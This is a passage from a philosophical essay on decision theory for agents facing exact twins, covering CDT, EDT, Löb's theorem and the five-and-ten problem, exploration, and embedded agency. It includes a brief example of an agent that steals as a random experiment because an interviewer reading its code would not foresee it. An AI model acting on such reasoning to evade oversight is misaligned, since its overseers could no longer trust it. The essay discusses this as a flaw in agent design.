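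Spohn discusses another way to avoid *a*, which Fishburn had pointed out. We can redefine a state as a list of what would happen if the agent took each of her options. The twin game has four such states: the twin cooperates whatever the agent does, defects whatever she does, does the same as her, or does the opposite. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, respectively, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2. None of these numbers implies a value for *a*.

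But the state in which the twin does the same as the agent consists of conditionals about what he would do if she acted differently. A causal theorist who thinks her act makes no difference to his must give this state a probability of zero, which leaves only the first two states, with probabilities *t* and 1 − *t*. Spohn himself finds the method unnatural and would rather avoid assigning probabilities to such conditionals.

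### Keeping *t* and giving up *p* and *q*

A causal agent could instead keep a precise *t* and have no *p* or *q* while she deliberates. If *t* is 0.55, she defects under the original payoffs and buys the ticket. If a lone defector receives 900,000, she cooperates, because cooperating is worth 550,000 and defecting 495,450. CDT therefore settles all of these choices, whereas EDT can't recommend anything without *p* and *q*.

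However, she must ignore the fact that her decision is evidence about the twin. This matters in the left-right game, where she is paid only if she and her twin go different ways. If she thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the twin goes left, going right is worth 11 and going left 4.5, so she goes right. But deciding to go right is evidence that the twin is going right too, which would make going left more attractive. Without *p* and *q*, she can't take this into account, so she can't carry out Skyrms's step-by-step deliberation or test whether her choice is ratifiable.

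She might set both *p* and *q* equal to *t*, on the grounds that a free choice is an intervention and so gives her no evidence about its surroundings. The formula for *a* then becomes 0/0, which puts no limit on *a*. But neither method works with an exact twin, because if she knows that the two acts match, *a* must equal *t*. To keep *t* without assigning *a*, she would have to stop believing that her twin is exact.

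### No probability at all, or a range

Spohn accepts that a deliberating agent has no *t*, and Hájek grants that other defenders of the thesis can accept this too. But suppose the twin is very likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, so that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. Then *t* is at least 0.8 whatever value *a* has, and it would be odd to insist that the agent has no opinion about whether the twin will cooperate.

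It seems better to let *t* range from *q* to *p*, here from 0.8 to 0.9. A causal agent can then take an option if it is best at every value in the range. Causal expected value changes at a constant rate as *t* changes, so with two options she only needs to check the two ends of the range. In the table, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2 unless the twin is exact. For the left-right game, *p* is the probability that the twin goes left given that the agent goes left, and *q* is the probability that the twin goes left given that the agent goes right.

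| Game | Range of *t* | Better option at the lower end | Better option at the upper end | Advice of CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original payoffs** | 0.2 to 0.9 | Defecting, by 1,000 | Defecting, by 1,000 | Defect |
| **Lone defector receives 900,000** | 0.2 to 0.9 | Cooperating, by 19,200 | Cooperating, by 89,900 | Cooperate |
| **The same, with an exact twin** | 0 to 1 | Defecting, by 1,000 | Cooperating, by 100,000 | None |
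| **Left-right game** | 0.2 to 0.9 | Going left, by 4 | Going right, by 17 | None |

Skyrms (1990) defines an act's causal expected value conditional on a proposition as its value calculated with the probabilities the states would have after conditioning on that proposition. In the twin game, the upper end of the range gives the causal values conditional on the agent's cooperating, and the lower end gives those conditional on her defecting. An option that is better at both ends is therefore the only ratifiable one. The range doesn't settle the choice when both options are ratifiable, as in the third row, or when neither is, as in the fourth. The agent can make the same comparisons directly from *p* and *q*, so she can reach the decisions in the first two rows even if she has no *t*.

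The range also doesn't settle whether the agent should take side bets. If the ticket that pays 1,000 when the twin cooperates costs 500, buying it has an expected loss of 300 at the lower end of the range and an expected gain of 400 at the upper end.

With a prize of 900,000 for a lone defector, CDT gives no advice when *q* is below roughly 0.01 and *p* is above that figure. If the twin cooperates half the time when his reasoning doesn't match the agent's, *q* is that low only when the probability of a match is above about 0.98. So in this game, the range fails to settle the choice only when the twin is nearly exact. A cautious agent could then choose the option with the better worst case. With an exact twin, both players would defect and receive 1,000 each, the same result as caution gave under Dohrn's rule.

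If *t* can be anywhere from *q* to *p*, *a* can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Hájek would not call this a gap, since a range is still a kind of probability, though an uninformative one. Levi accepts imprecise probabilities in general, but for an agent's own options he requires the set of permissible probabilities to be empty. Accepting the range therefore weakens his thesis, but only slightly, because the range still gives the agent no idea of what she will do.

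To keep *a* completely open, she must also ignore any evidence that would narrow the range of *t*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, thinking that the twin is more likely than not to cooperate would make *a* greater than about 0.43. She may revise *p* and *q* when she learns more about him, but she can't form any opinion about where *t* lies between them.

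## Probabilities given an option the agent is certain not to take

Even a range for *t* depends on *p* and *q*, and the ratio formula gives both only if the agent's probability for each option is above zero. Some agents cannot meet this condition. A probability function assigns 1 to every logical truth, and logic determines what a deterministic program returns for given inputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent who has a probability function and knows her own source code must know her own act. If she will cooperate, *a* is 1 and the formula gives 0/0 for *q*.

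Demski and Garrabrant think the problem can also arise for real agents, though less certainly, because an agent who does not know every logical truth can still work out what she will do. Anyone who describes the agent from outside faces the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act the agent does not perform. Probabilities conditional on those acts are then undefined, so they cannot be used to compare her act with the alternatives.

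### Five dollars or ten

An agent who is certain of her act might simply carry it out and ignore the undefined value. The five-and-ten problem shows why this is risky. An agent who cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a computer program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays it whatever it takes. The program works as follows:

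1. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5.
3. Otherwise it takes 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5, although one would expect it to find none and take 10. It proves the statement *P*, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". In formal logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so the claim about taking 10 is true if the program doesn't take 10.

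The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, it can prove *P*. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

Suppose there is a proof of *P*. The agent will find it and take 5. The first half of *P* is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take 10. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's logic is strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem *P* is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes 5.

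Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer does not help, because the program finds the proof by searching longer. The problem can also arise without the program's bias towards 10 as the default. A program that acts on the first proof it finds about both options will take 10 in this simple world, where the non-spurious proof is very short. But spurious proofs hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the program may find one first.

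The error is harder to prevent when the agent has a twin. In the comments on the forum post *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant imagines two agents with the same code. Each chooses between the bills, and they get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the designer makes them disregard any proof about their own acts. Each can still prove by Löb's theorem that the other takes 5, so taking 10 looks worthless, but each can also prove that they will choose the same bill, so taking 10 looks best. If they take 5 whenever their proofs conflict, they both take 5, as the spurious proof requires.

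People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who is sure she will take the ten may have to suppose that she has gone blind to imagine taking the five. This is absurd but harmless, because she still ranks the five lower. The program makes an equally absurd assumption about the ten, which leads it to take the five.

The problem may be the logic the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Such a logic might block the self-fulfilling proof. But an agent who learnt in some other way that she would take 5 could still derive any claim about taking 10, unless she also gave up the rule that a conditional is true whenever its condition is false.

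### Staying uncertain

The simplest fix is to keep *a* strictly between 0 and 1. With an exact twin, *p* is then 1 and *q* is 0, provided that the agent remains certain that the two acts will match. But the most obvious reason for her to doubt what she will do is that something may go wrong with her alone, and then the acts would not match.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two options and will take the better one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Its probabilities given the better option are well defined, but they describe what follows a cosmic ray strike rather than a deliberate choice. In that case the agent is damaged and would pay a large sum for someone to reset it. The better option therefore looks worse, and the agent never takes it deliberately.

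The same can happen with a twin. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that she and her twin will both defect. Their shared reasoning might still lead both to cooperate, or a fault with a probability of one in a billion might make her cooperate alone. Then *p* is the probability that both cooperate divided by the total probability that she cooperates.

| Probability that both decide to cooperate | *p* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
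|---|---|---|---|
| **One in a hundred** | 0.9999999 | 999,999.90 | 1,000 |
| **One in a billion** | 0.5 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| **One in ten trillion** | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the agent trusts her decision to defect far more than she trusts her circuits. If she cooperated, it would almost certainly be because of a fault that her twin did not share, so EDT favours defecting, which in turn supports her certainty that she will defect.

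Cooperation is a little less stable. If the agent is nearly certain that both will cooperate, a defection would probably be an accident that left her twin cooperating, so defecting looks better by almost a thousand. But as she leans towards defecting, it becomes more probable that both will decide to defect, and *q* falls again. With the same fault rate, the options tie when the probability of a joint decision to defect is about one in a trillion. Ordinary uncertainty therefore does little harm to an agent who is going to cooperate, but it may not be enough to help one who is going to defect.

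### Exploring at random

A more active repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each option at random with a small probability ε. She then sees the result of the neglected option instead of only imagining it. In the five-and-ten problem, she occasionally takes the ten, gets ten dollars, and learns over many similar games that it is the better choice.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to predict when she will explore. If she could, she might treat her ordinary choices as a separate kind of case and learn nothing about them. One way to prevent this is a rule that if she becomes too sure she will take one act, she takes another.

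Some exploratory actions, such as switching oneself off, can't be undone. Exploration may also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare, random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it or may forgive it, so she would conclude that stealing benefits her. But if stealing were her policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

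*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes another difficulty, which can arise when a designer confines exploration to an early stage of the agent's reasoning so that the finished agent can learn from it without taking the risks. If the finished agent can tell that this is not an occasion for exploring, the options she doesn't take again have probability zero. She could ignore the observation that reveals this, but it may also contain information she needs.

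A commenter there calls exploration a hack. Another replies that gamblers facing several slot machines have to explore, or they would never correct an unlucky first impression. But those gamblers play many rounds and can use what they learn. In a game the agent plays once, exploration seems only to make the conditional probability defined, so it doesn't solve the problem for a single twin game unless the agent can draw on a record of earlier games.

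### Whether the twin explores too

Such a record is useful only if it shows what the copy does when the agent makes an ordinary choice. Suppose both players normally cooperate, but each defects as an experiment in one game in a hundred. They may experiment in the same games or independently.

| How the players explore | *p* | *q* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
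| **Together** | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| **Independently** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |

If the agent and its twin explore independently, EDT recommends defecting. A slight tendency to explore together is enough to reverse this. Let *r* be the probability that the twin explores given that the agent does. Then *p* − *q* = (*r* − 0.01)/0.99, which exceeds 0.001 when *r* is above about 0.011.

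Exact twins must explore together, just as their dice must show the same number. Two programs explore together if they compute their "random" numbers from the same starting value. They also do so under the rule about becoming too sure of an act, because both become equally sure at the same moment. Machines that use noise from their own hardware explore independently.

The commenter Gurkenglas, replying to Garrabrant's twin version of the five-and-ten problem, treats the two random sources as independent. If both agents intend to take 10 and each has a chance ε of taking 5, they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and each expects 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is close to 10. The calculation is correct, but it assumes the agents already intend to take 10. If they intend to take 5 and ε is 0.01, an agent who explores by taking 10 nearly always meets a twin who takes 5. She will average 0.10 when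 she takes 10 and 4.95 when she takes 5, so she will keep taking 5. If the two always explored at the same time, she would find that taking 10 always pays 10.

Garrabrant thinks that an agent with a true source of private randomness can carry out CDT, because it can vary its act without changing anything else. Independent exploration therefore measures what the act causes. Price's random-assignment test does too when the device assigns only one player's act.

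So the measured *p* and *q* carry over to ordinary choices if the twins explore together, because their acts match both when they explore and when they choose ordinarily. If they explore independently, the *q* of 0.99 applies to a defection that the twin doesn't share. An agent who relies on this *q* will decide to defect, and so will a twin who has the same record and reasons the same way. In the next game they will usually each receive a thousand.

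A longer record may contain better evidence. Suppose the pair have decided to cooperate in half their games and to defect in the other half, and each has independently done the opposite in one game in ten. Over the whole record, *p* is 0.82 and *q* is 0.18. The record that mixes a trusting town with a suspicious one gave the same figures, but there the correlation came from the agent's town, which is settled before she deliberates, while here it comes from a shared decision that she has yet to make. If she separated the games by what the pair had decided, she would remove the correlation that matters to her choice.

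### Conditional probability without a ratio

Hájek proposes instead that we stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. If a point is chosen at random on the earth's surface, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere, given that it lies exactly on the equator, is surely one half. The ratio formula gives 0/0, because the point has probability zero of lying exactly on the equator.

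Karl Popper had already worked out axioms for conditional probabilities that don't depend on unconditional ones. A Popper function assigns a number to each pair of propositions. For any condition that isn't absurd, the probabilities given that condition obey the usual laws, and the condition itself has probability 1. The function must also satisfy

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

An unconditional probability is a probability given a logical truth. Where the ratio formula works, Popper's rule agrees with it.

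An agent who is certain to cooperate can now have a *q*, but the rule barely limits it. The probability that she defects and her twin cooperates must equal *q* × 0, which is 0 whatever *q* is. Even certainty that she and an exact twin will match does not determine *q*. She is certain that both will cooperate, so a mismatch has probability zero whether *q* is 0 or 1. For *q* to equal 0, she must also be certain of a match given that she defects. Her reason would be that the same process produces both acts. A causal theorist would instead hold the twin's act fixed, which makes *q* equal 1. Popper's axioms, like Spohn's sequences, allow both views.

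Hájek's example also differs from the agent's problem because the point could have fallen on the equator, whereas a deterministic program that returned a different output from the same inputs would contradict logic and its own code. In Popper's system, every proposition has probability 1 given an absurd condition. If her defecting counts as absurd, then given that she defects, the twin's cooperating and the twin's defecting each have probability 1. The evidential formula then values defecting at 1,001,000 + 1,000 = 1,002,000, more than anyone can win in the game. Popper functions therefore help an agent who is certain of her act for ordinary reasons, but an agent who has proved what she will do must first find a way to treat the alternative as possible.

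### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first part a counterpossible. The usual accounts of what would have happened rely on possible situations in which the first part is true, and here there are none. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of making such reasoning precise for an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses a policy for responding to every possible observation. There is nothing to observe in the twin game, so a policy there is just an act.

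One way uses a graph of the choice. Causal theorists often set the agent's act to a chosen value in such a graph and leave the twin's act alone. Soares and Fallenstein instead add a node for the decision algorithm that both players run, with an arrow to each player's act, and set the value of that node. Both players then take the same act, so the agent compares 1,000,000 for cooperating with 1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. The calculation doesn't divide by the probability of an act, so it works even if she knows what she will do. Functional decision theory also varies the output of a shared decision process.

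It can also handle an inexact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a separate source of randomness that affects only the opponent. In the twin game this gives a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.2, and the agent cooperates.

This approach is limited because nobody knows how to draw the graph in general. A detailed description of the world contains molecules or transistors rather than algorithms. Two machines may run the same algorithm in different programming languages, and someone may act on a rough model of the agent without running any of her code. For an exact twin, the game's description already includes the arrows, but it then also assumes an answer to the disputed question of what else changes when we suppose that her algorithm returns an output that it doesn't actually return.

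The other way uses proofs and does not require anyone to locate the copies. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, she checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that one of her options leads to it, and she takes the first option for which such a proof exists. When she plays against an exact twin, the axioms do not prove that either option brings her 1,001,000, but they do prove that cooperating brings her 1,000,000, because both acts come from the same program. She therefore cooperates.

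The order of this agent's search protects her from the error made by the agent that took five dollars. Suppose the axioms proved that she would not cooperate. They would then also prove, vacuously, that cooperating brings 1,001,000. Since this is the best outcome on her list, she would find the proof immediately and cooperate, contrary to what the axioms had proved. So if the axioms are sound, there is no option they prove she won't take. Other designs prevent the error with an explicit rule that the agent takes any option she has proved she won't take, which programmers call "playing chicken with the universe".

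The protection applies only to the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the procedure to advise a program that always returns "low", in a game where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. One can prove from the axioms that the program never returns "medium", and therefore also that returning "medium" would yield 3, so the procedure may recommend "medium". So an onlooker who has worked out what a pair of twins will do can't use this method to judge whether they are choosing well.

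The method has other limits. No ordinary computer can decide in every case whether a proof exists. In a world with chance events, there may be no proof that an option leads to a definite outcome. If the agent instead conditions probabilities on her act, she may again have to divide by zero. Even with a complete set of proofs, she can do badly against someone who isn't her twin. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who expects the agent to predict him writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1. Two exact twins who use the procedure would each write 5.

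Jessica Taylor's subjective implication decision theory tries to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent believes that she runs on a particular computer, meaning that its actions will always match hers, and that a second computer has the same initial state and obeys the same laws. She doesn't identify herself with a computation whose output is fixed by logic. As long as both computers receive the same inputs, her beliefs imply that both will cooperate if she cooperates and both will defect if she defects. In Taylor's example, joint cooperation yields 10 and joint defection yields 1, so she cooperates. CDT, by contrast, would vary only the first computer's action when comparing her options.

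For an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, this clearly explains why *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. But if she also believes that she will cooperate, her beliefs imply every conditional that begins "if I defect". Taylor later acknowledged that the theory permits spurious conclusions unless one adds something like the rule of playing chicken. Like the agent that searches for proofs, an agent who follows this theory can compare her options safely only if she never proves what she will do.

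### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

*FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", describes a decision theory that lets the agent be certain of her act. Demski, who wrote it, credits the name and much of the idea to Garrabrant. The agent starts with an opinion about how the world would respond to each set of probabilities she might adopt. For example, a news network's forecast of a bank run may cause the run, while a calm forecast may prevent it, so either forecast could prove accurate. The agent may adopt only a fixed point, which is a set of probabilities that would be correct if she adopted it, and she picks the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

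Acts then need no separate treatment. For example, a robot's motor might switch on with exactly the probability the robot assigns to the motor being on, so the robot moves by expecting to move. This resembles Joyce's view that an intention is partly a belief that makes itself true, but here the agent chooses the belief for its consequences.

With an exact twin, she believes that if she adopts a probability *a* of cooperating, both players will cooperate with probability *a* and will otherwise both defect. Every *a* is then a fixed point, with an expected value of

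1,000,000*a* + 1,000(1 − *a*).

This is highest at *a* = 1, so she becomes certain that both will cooperate, and they do. She doesn't need *q*, because she compares certainty of joint cooperation with certainty of joint defection, and each would be correct if she adopted it. If she thought the twin's act did not depend on her beliefs, she would choose *a* = 0 and defect. Her opinion about how the world responds to her beliefs therefore replaces *p* and *q*. Demski himself thinks this way of cooperating is little better than what EDT offers.

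The more serious problem is how she could learn to have the right opinion. Suppose one hypothesis correctly says that both players cooperate with whatever probability she adopts, while a rival says that the true probability is always half of that. If she gives the rival a weight *w*, a fixed point must satisfy

*a* = (1 − *w*)*a* + *w*(*a*/2).

If *w* is above zero, the only solution is *a* = 0, so she defects. At *a* = 0 both hypotheses correctly predict defection, so nothing she observes will ever count against the rival hypothesis. She is in much the same position as the program that takes five dollars, although she has not relied on a misleading proof.

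It can help to wire each player's motor so that she cooperates if *a* is clearly above one half and defects if it is clearly below, with a steep change in between. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, *a* = 2/3 is a fixed point, since the correct hypothesis then predicts cooperation with probability 1 and the rival with probability 1/3. She adopts this value and cooperates, which favours the correct hypothesis. This works only if the rival starts with less than two thirds of the weight. A designer could also make the motor favour better outcomes, but Demski objects that the motor would then be making the decision.

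### Agents that learn to predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each specifying how the agent and its surroundings behave. It updates its opinions after each observation and each of its own acts, so its act can be evidence about another agent. It then chooses by the evidential rule.

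To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history of acts and observations has a positive probability. They point out that the agent can meet this condition by giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. But the cosmic-ray objection applies here too. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.999 to a universe in which it and its exact copy both cooperate, and 0.001 to one in which each tosses a fair coin. If it defects, it must be in the random universe, so *q* is 0.5, while *p* is 0.99975. With the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use, which are the same as in Spohn's prisoner's dilemma (0, 1, 2 and 3), cooperating is worth 1.9995 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects.

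The agent needs to give weight to the right alternatives. If it moves a probability of 0.0005 from the first universe to one in which both copies defect, *q* falls to 0.25. Defecting is then worth only 1.5, so the agent cooperates. Its probability of defecting is still tiny, but its view of what would happen if it defected has changed.

Meulemans and colleagues include such alternatives in an example with repeated play, in which the agent cares only about the current round. The agent gives probability α to the other player following exactly the same policy, and otherwise treats the two policies as independent. In the first round, *p* − *q* equals α, just as it equals *s* in the simple model of an imperfect copy. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates if α is above one half. For any history, its hypotheses also include policies that match that history and then cooperate forever or defect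 forever, so both options always have a positive probability.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the agent gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth. But this result covers only what actually happens. When discussing agents that don't model themselves, they note that a false belief about an act the agent never takes can last forever. An agent may be convinced that any change of policy would be disastrous, and so never make the change that would correct this belief. An agent that predicts its own acts can still have this problem.

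The agent can still learn about one option from experience of the other, if its hypotheses include a reason for its choices to match its copy's. Suppose α starts at 0.3, so the agent and its exact copy both defect. Identical policies always match, while independent ones may not, so each match raises α. If half of the remaining policies, by weight, would have defected in each round, α rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.63 after two. The agent then cooperates for the first time, although it has never seen what its copy does when it cooperates. But if the agent began by giving half of the total weight to a policy of always defecting, repeated matches would be fairly likely even between independent players. In that case α never rises above 0.46, and both copies defect forever.

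## Whether determinism changes which probabilities to use

An agent may have both *p* and *q* and still wonder whether to choose by them. Under CDT, she replaces both with *t* because her act doesn't influence her twin's. But if the past and the laws of nature determine what she does, they also determine that an exact twin does the same. Some philosophers think this gives her a kind of control over her twin, or at least a reason to ignore outcomes in which they act differently.

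### Settling what an exact double does

In his story of a symmetrical universe, Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, comes to what looks like a huge mirror, pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. He infers that the universe must be deterministic too, since otherwise his double could not have moved exactly as he did. He doesn't think that he causes the double's acts. If a snake creeps up on each of them, Leslie's fear makes Leslie run and the double's fear makes the double run. His argument is this:

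1. The double cannot fail to do what Leslie does.
2. So if Leslie threw a stone, the double would throw one too, and Leslie can ensure this by throwing one himself.
3. For getting something done, being able to ensure it is as good as being able to cause it.
4. Leslie should therefore choose as if he controlled both throws.

Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causing". Unlike causation, it always runs in both directions, and it can run backwards in time. If a predictor has a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than he does, his choice quasi-causes the choice the model has already made.

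In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a similar argument about two copies of a deterministic program in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. If the programmers made the copies on Monday and the copies choose on Friday, their state on Monday already fixes the choice. The argument runs as follows:

1. The copies run the same program on the same inputs, so their acts cannot differ.
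2. A copy can still be free to cooperate or defect, although its state on Monday is compatible with only one of these.
3. By choosing, it therefore settles what that state was always going to produce, in itself and in the other copy.
4. The only outcomes open to it are joint cooperation and joint defection.
5. It should therefore cooperate.

The fourth step is the weak point. If the program is going to defect, joint cooperation is just as impossible as lone defection, so impossibility alone can't be the reason to ignore lone defection. Until a copy finishes deliberating, it knows that the two acts will match but not whether both will be cooperation or defection, so it can rule out lone defection but not joint cooperation. The argument still works if we restate it in terms of what the agent can rule out, but it is then much closer to EDT than the talk of control suggests.

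A causal theorist answers that the double's act is evidence about the agent's act, not an effect of it. Leslie quotes Lewis's view that a prisoner's partner will confess or not regardless of what the prisoner does. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the account of conditionals that explains Lewis's "regardless". On Lewis's account, we judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently by imagining a world with the same past until just before her act. If the laws are deterministic, a small violation of them, which Lewis calls a miracle, changes what she does. The miracle happens only on her side, so her double still does what he actually does. Lewis can therefore reject Leslie's second step and say that if Leslie had thrown a stone, the symmetry would have broken.

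Leslie replies with an example in which an actor watches him and tries to copy whatever he does, and nearly always succeeds. In a table of the four possible outcomes, defecting still looks better whatever the actor does, yet it would be foolish to defect. Causal theorists agree, because Leslie's act causes the actor's, and they apply dominance only to things the agent can't influence. So the example shows that dominance requires some kind of independence between the acts, but it doesn't show that causal independence isn't enough.

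### Betting on the past and on the laws

Arif Ahmed devised cases that exploit the miracles. In one of them, as Kment restates it, an agent decides whether to raise her arm. She is certain that determinism is true and that she can't influence the past or the laws. Let *N* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, makes it necessary that she keeps her arm down. Her choice is also a bet on *N*, in dollars:

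| | *N* is true | *N* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise the arm** | 10 | −1 |
| **Keep it down** | 1 | −10 |

If *x* is her probability for *N*, then under CDT, the value of raising her arm is 11*x* − 1 and the value of keeping it down is 11*x* − 10, so raising it is better by 9 whatever *x* is. But she knows that if she raises it, *N* is false and she loses a dollar, and if she keeps it down, *N* is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed concludes that she should keep it down, as EDT recommends, and Kment agrees.

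These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin, except with yesterday's state of the universe in the twin's place. Keeping the arm down corresponds to cooperating, and *N* corresponds to the twin's cooperating. Anyone who would keep her arm down but defect against an exact twin must therefore explain the difference. She can't appeal to causal influence, because she has none over the twin or over yesterday's state. The twin does make a choice of his own, but it is hard to see why this should matter if his choice is determined.

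In Ahmed's other case, an agent is confident that a proposition *L* is true, and certain that if it is true, it is a deterministic law. She can assert *L* or deny it, and she gets 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. It seems obvious that she should assert *L*, but CDT never values asserting it more highly than denying it. Suppose *L* is true and she asserts it. By Lewis's account, denying it would have taken a miracle, which would have made *L* false and her denial true. So whenever asserting *L* would be correct, denying it would have been correct too.

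One response is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. This gives the intuitive answer to both bets, but Kment constructs another bet on which it fails. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but the bet is now on whether the laws, whatever they might be, combine with yesterday's actual state to keep her arm down. If she holds the laws fixed whichever option she supposes, whether this proposition is true doesn't depend on her act, so under CDT she should again raise her arm and lose a dollar. Varying the past also doesn't settle what to do with a twin, since a slight difference in the agent's brain alone would leave the twin's act unchanged.

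### Elga's proof

Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out and answers. An agent is very confident of a deterministic theory *D*. Let *H* be the fullest description of the past conditions under which *D* implies that she raises her hand. She considers two problems, with the same two acts in each:

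| | Bet on the theory | Newcomb bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise the hand** | 1 if *D* is true | 1,000,000 if *H* is true |
| **Keep it down** | 1 if *D* is false | 1,000 for certain, plus 1,000,000 if *H* is true |

In the bet on the theory, it seems she should raise her hand. In the Newcomb bet, CDT recommends keeping it down, because *H* is about the past, and this recommendation must hold however small the certain bonus is. Elga assumes that when she supposes an act, she gives no probability to combinations that contradict the meaning of *H*. She can't suppose that *D* and *H* are true and her hand stays down, or that *D* is true, *H* is false and she raises it. The proof then needs only a few steps:

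1. Let *x* be the probability of *D* on the supposition that she raises her hand. The bet on *D* is worth *x*.
2. On that supposition, *D* can't be true unless *H* is, so *H* has a probability of at least *x*.
3. For CDT to favour keeping her hand down in the Newcomb bet, however small the bonus, *H* must be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down. So there too its probability is at least *x*.
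4. But if her hand is down and *H* is true, *D* must be false. On that supposition, *D* is therefore false with a probability of at least *x*.
5. So the bet against *D* is worth at least *x*, and raising her hand is not the better bet.

If *x* is 0.9, for instance, she must consider betting against a theory she firmly believes to be at least as good as betting on it. No single set of probabilities supports both answers that Elga's causal theorist wants to give.

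One could reject Elga's assumption by allowing impossible worlds, where the past and the laws stay as they are even though together they rule out what the agent does. Kment notes that this approach handles the bet on *L* but still fails for the bet on the past.

### The laws as a predictor

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. She treats *D* as a very accurate predictor, which foresees a raised hand exactly when *H* is true. The agent's opinion about the prediction depends on what she expects to do, and the prizes on offer can reasonably change that expectation. Here Fusco relies on Skyrms's model of deliberation.

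Fusco gives the example of a woman who can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if she predicted that the woman would stay, or 15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the woman would go. The woman is initially 75 per cent confident that she will stay, so staying is worth 7.50 dollars and going 3.75. As she deliberates, she becomes surer of staying, and she stays. In a second problem, a predictor has paid 20 dollars into the woman's bank account if she predicted that the woman would stay, and another 5 dollars are waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is now better by 5 dollars whatever the prediction was, so the woman becomes sure of going. She starts both problems with the same opinions but ends with different ones. Fusco argues that an agent can likewise become confident of *H* when she bets on the theory and doubtful of it in the Newcomb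 bet.

If the woman faces both problems at once, staying is worth 22.50 and going is worth 23.75. This doesn't count against CDT, because when the payoffs are added together, neither option is better under every possible prediction. Similarly, when the prize for betting on *D* is larger than the bonus in the Newcomb bet, combining Elga's problems no longer gives a Newcomb problem.

Unlike Skyrms, Fusco lets an agent move towards any ratifiable option, even if the first steps look like a loss. This helps in the twin game where a lone defector receives only 900,000. Under Skyrms's rules, an agent who starts with an *a* of 0.005 ends up defecting. Fusco would let her move to cooperating, because she would endorse cooperating once she was confident she would do it. With the original payoffs, only defecting is ratifiable, so the agent still defects against her exact twin.

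The reply shows that Elga's proof can't simply combine the two problems, but the bet on the theory still raises a difficulty. Suppose the agent has become almost certain of *D* and of raising her hand, and therefore of *H*. Since *H* is about the past, a causal theorist should hold it fixed when supposing that the agent keeps her hand down. On that supposition *D* is false, so the bet against *D* wins. Betting against *D* is therefore at least as good as betting on it, whatever the agent's option probabilities. To avoid this, the agent would have to hold *D* fixed and let *H* vary when she bets on the theory, and do the reverse in the Newcomb bet. Fusco argues that her view need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the bet on the theory seems to require an answer.

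### Leaving out what cannot happen

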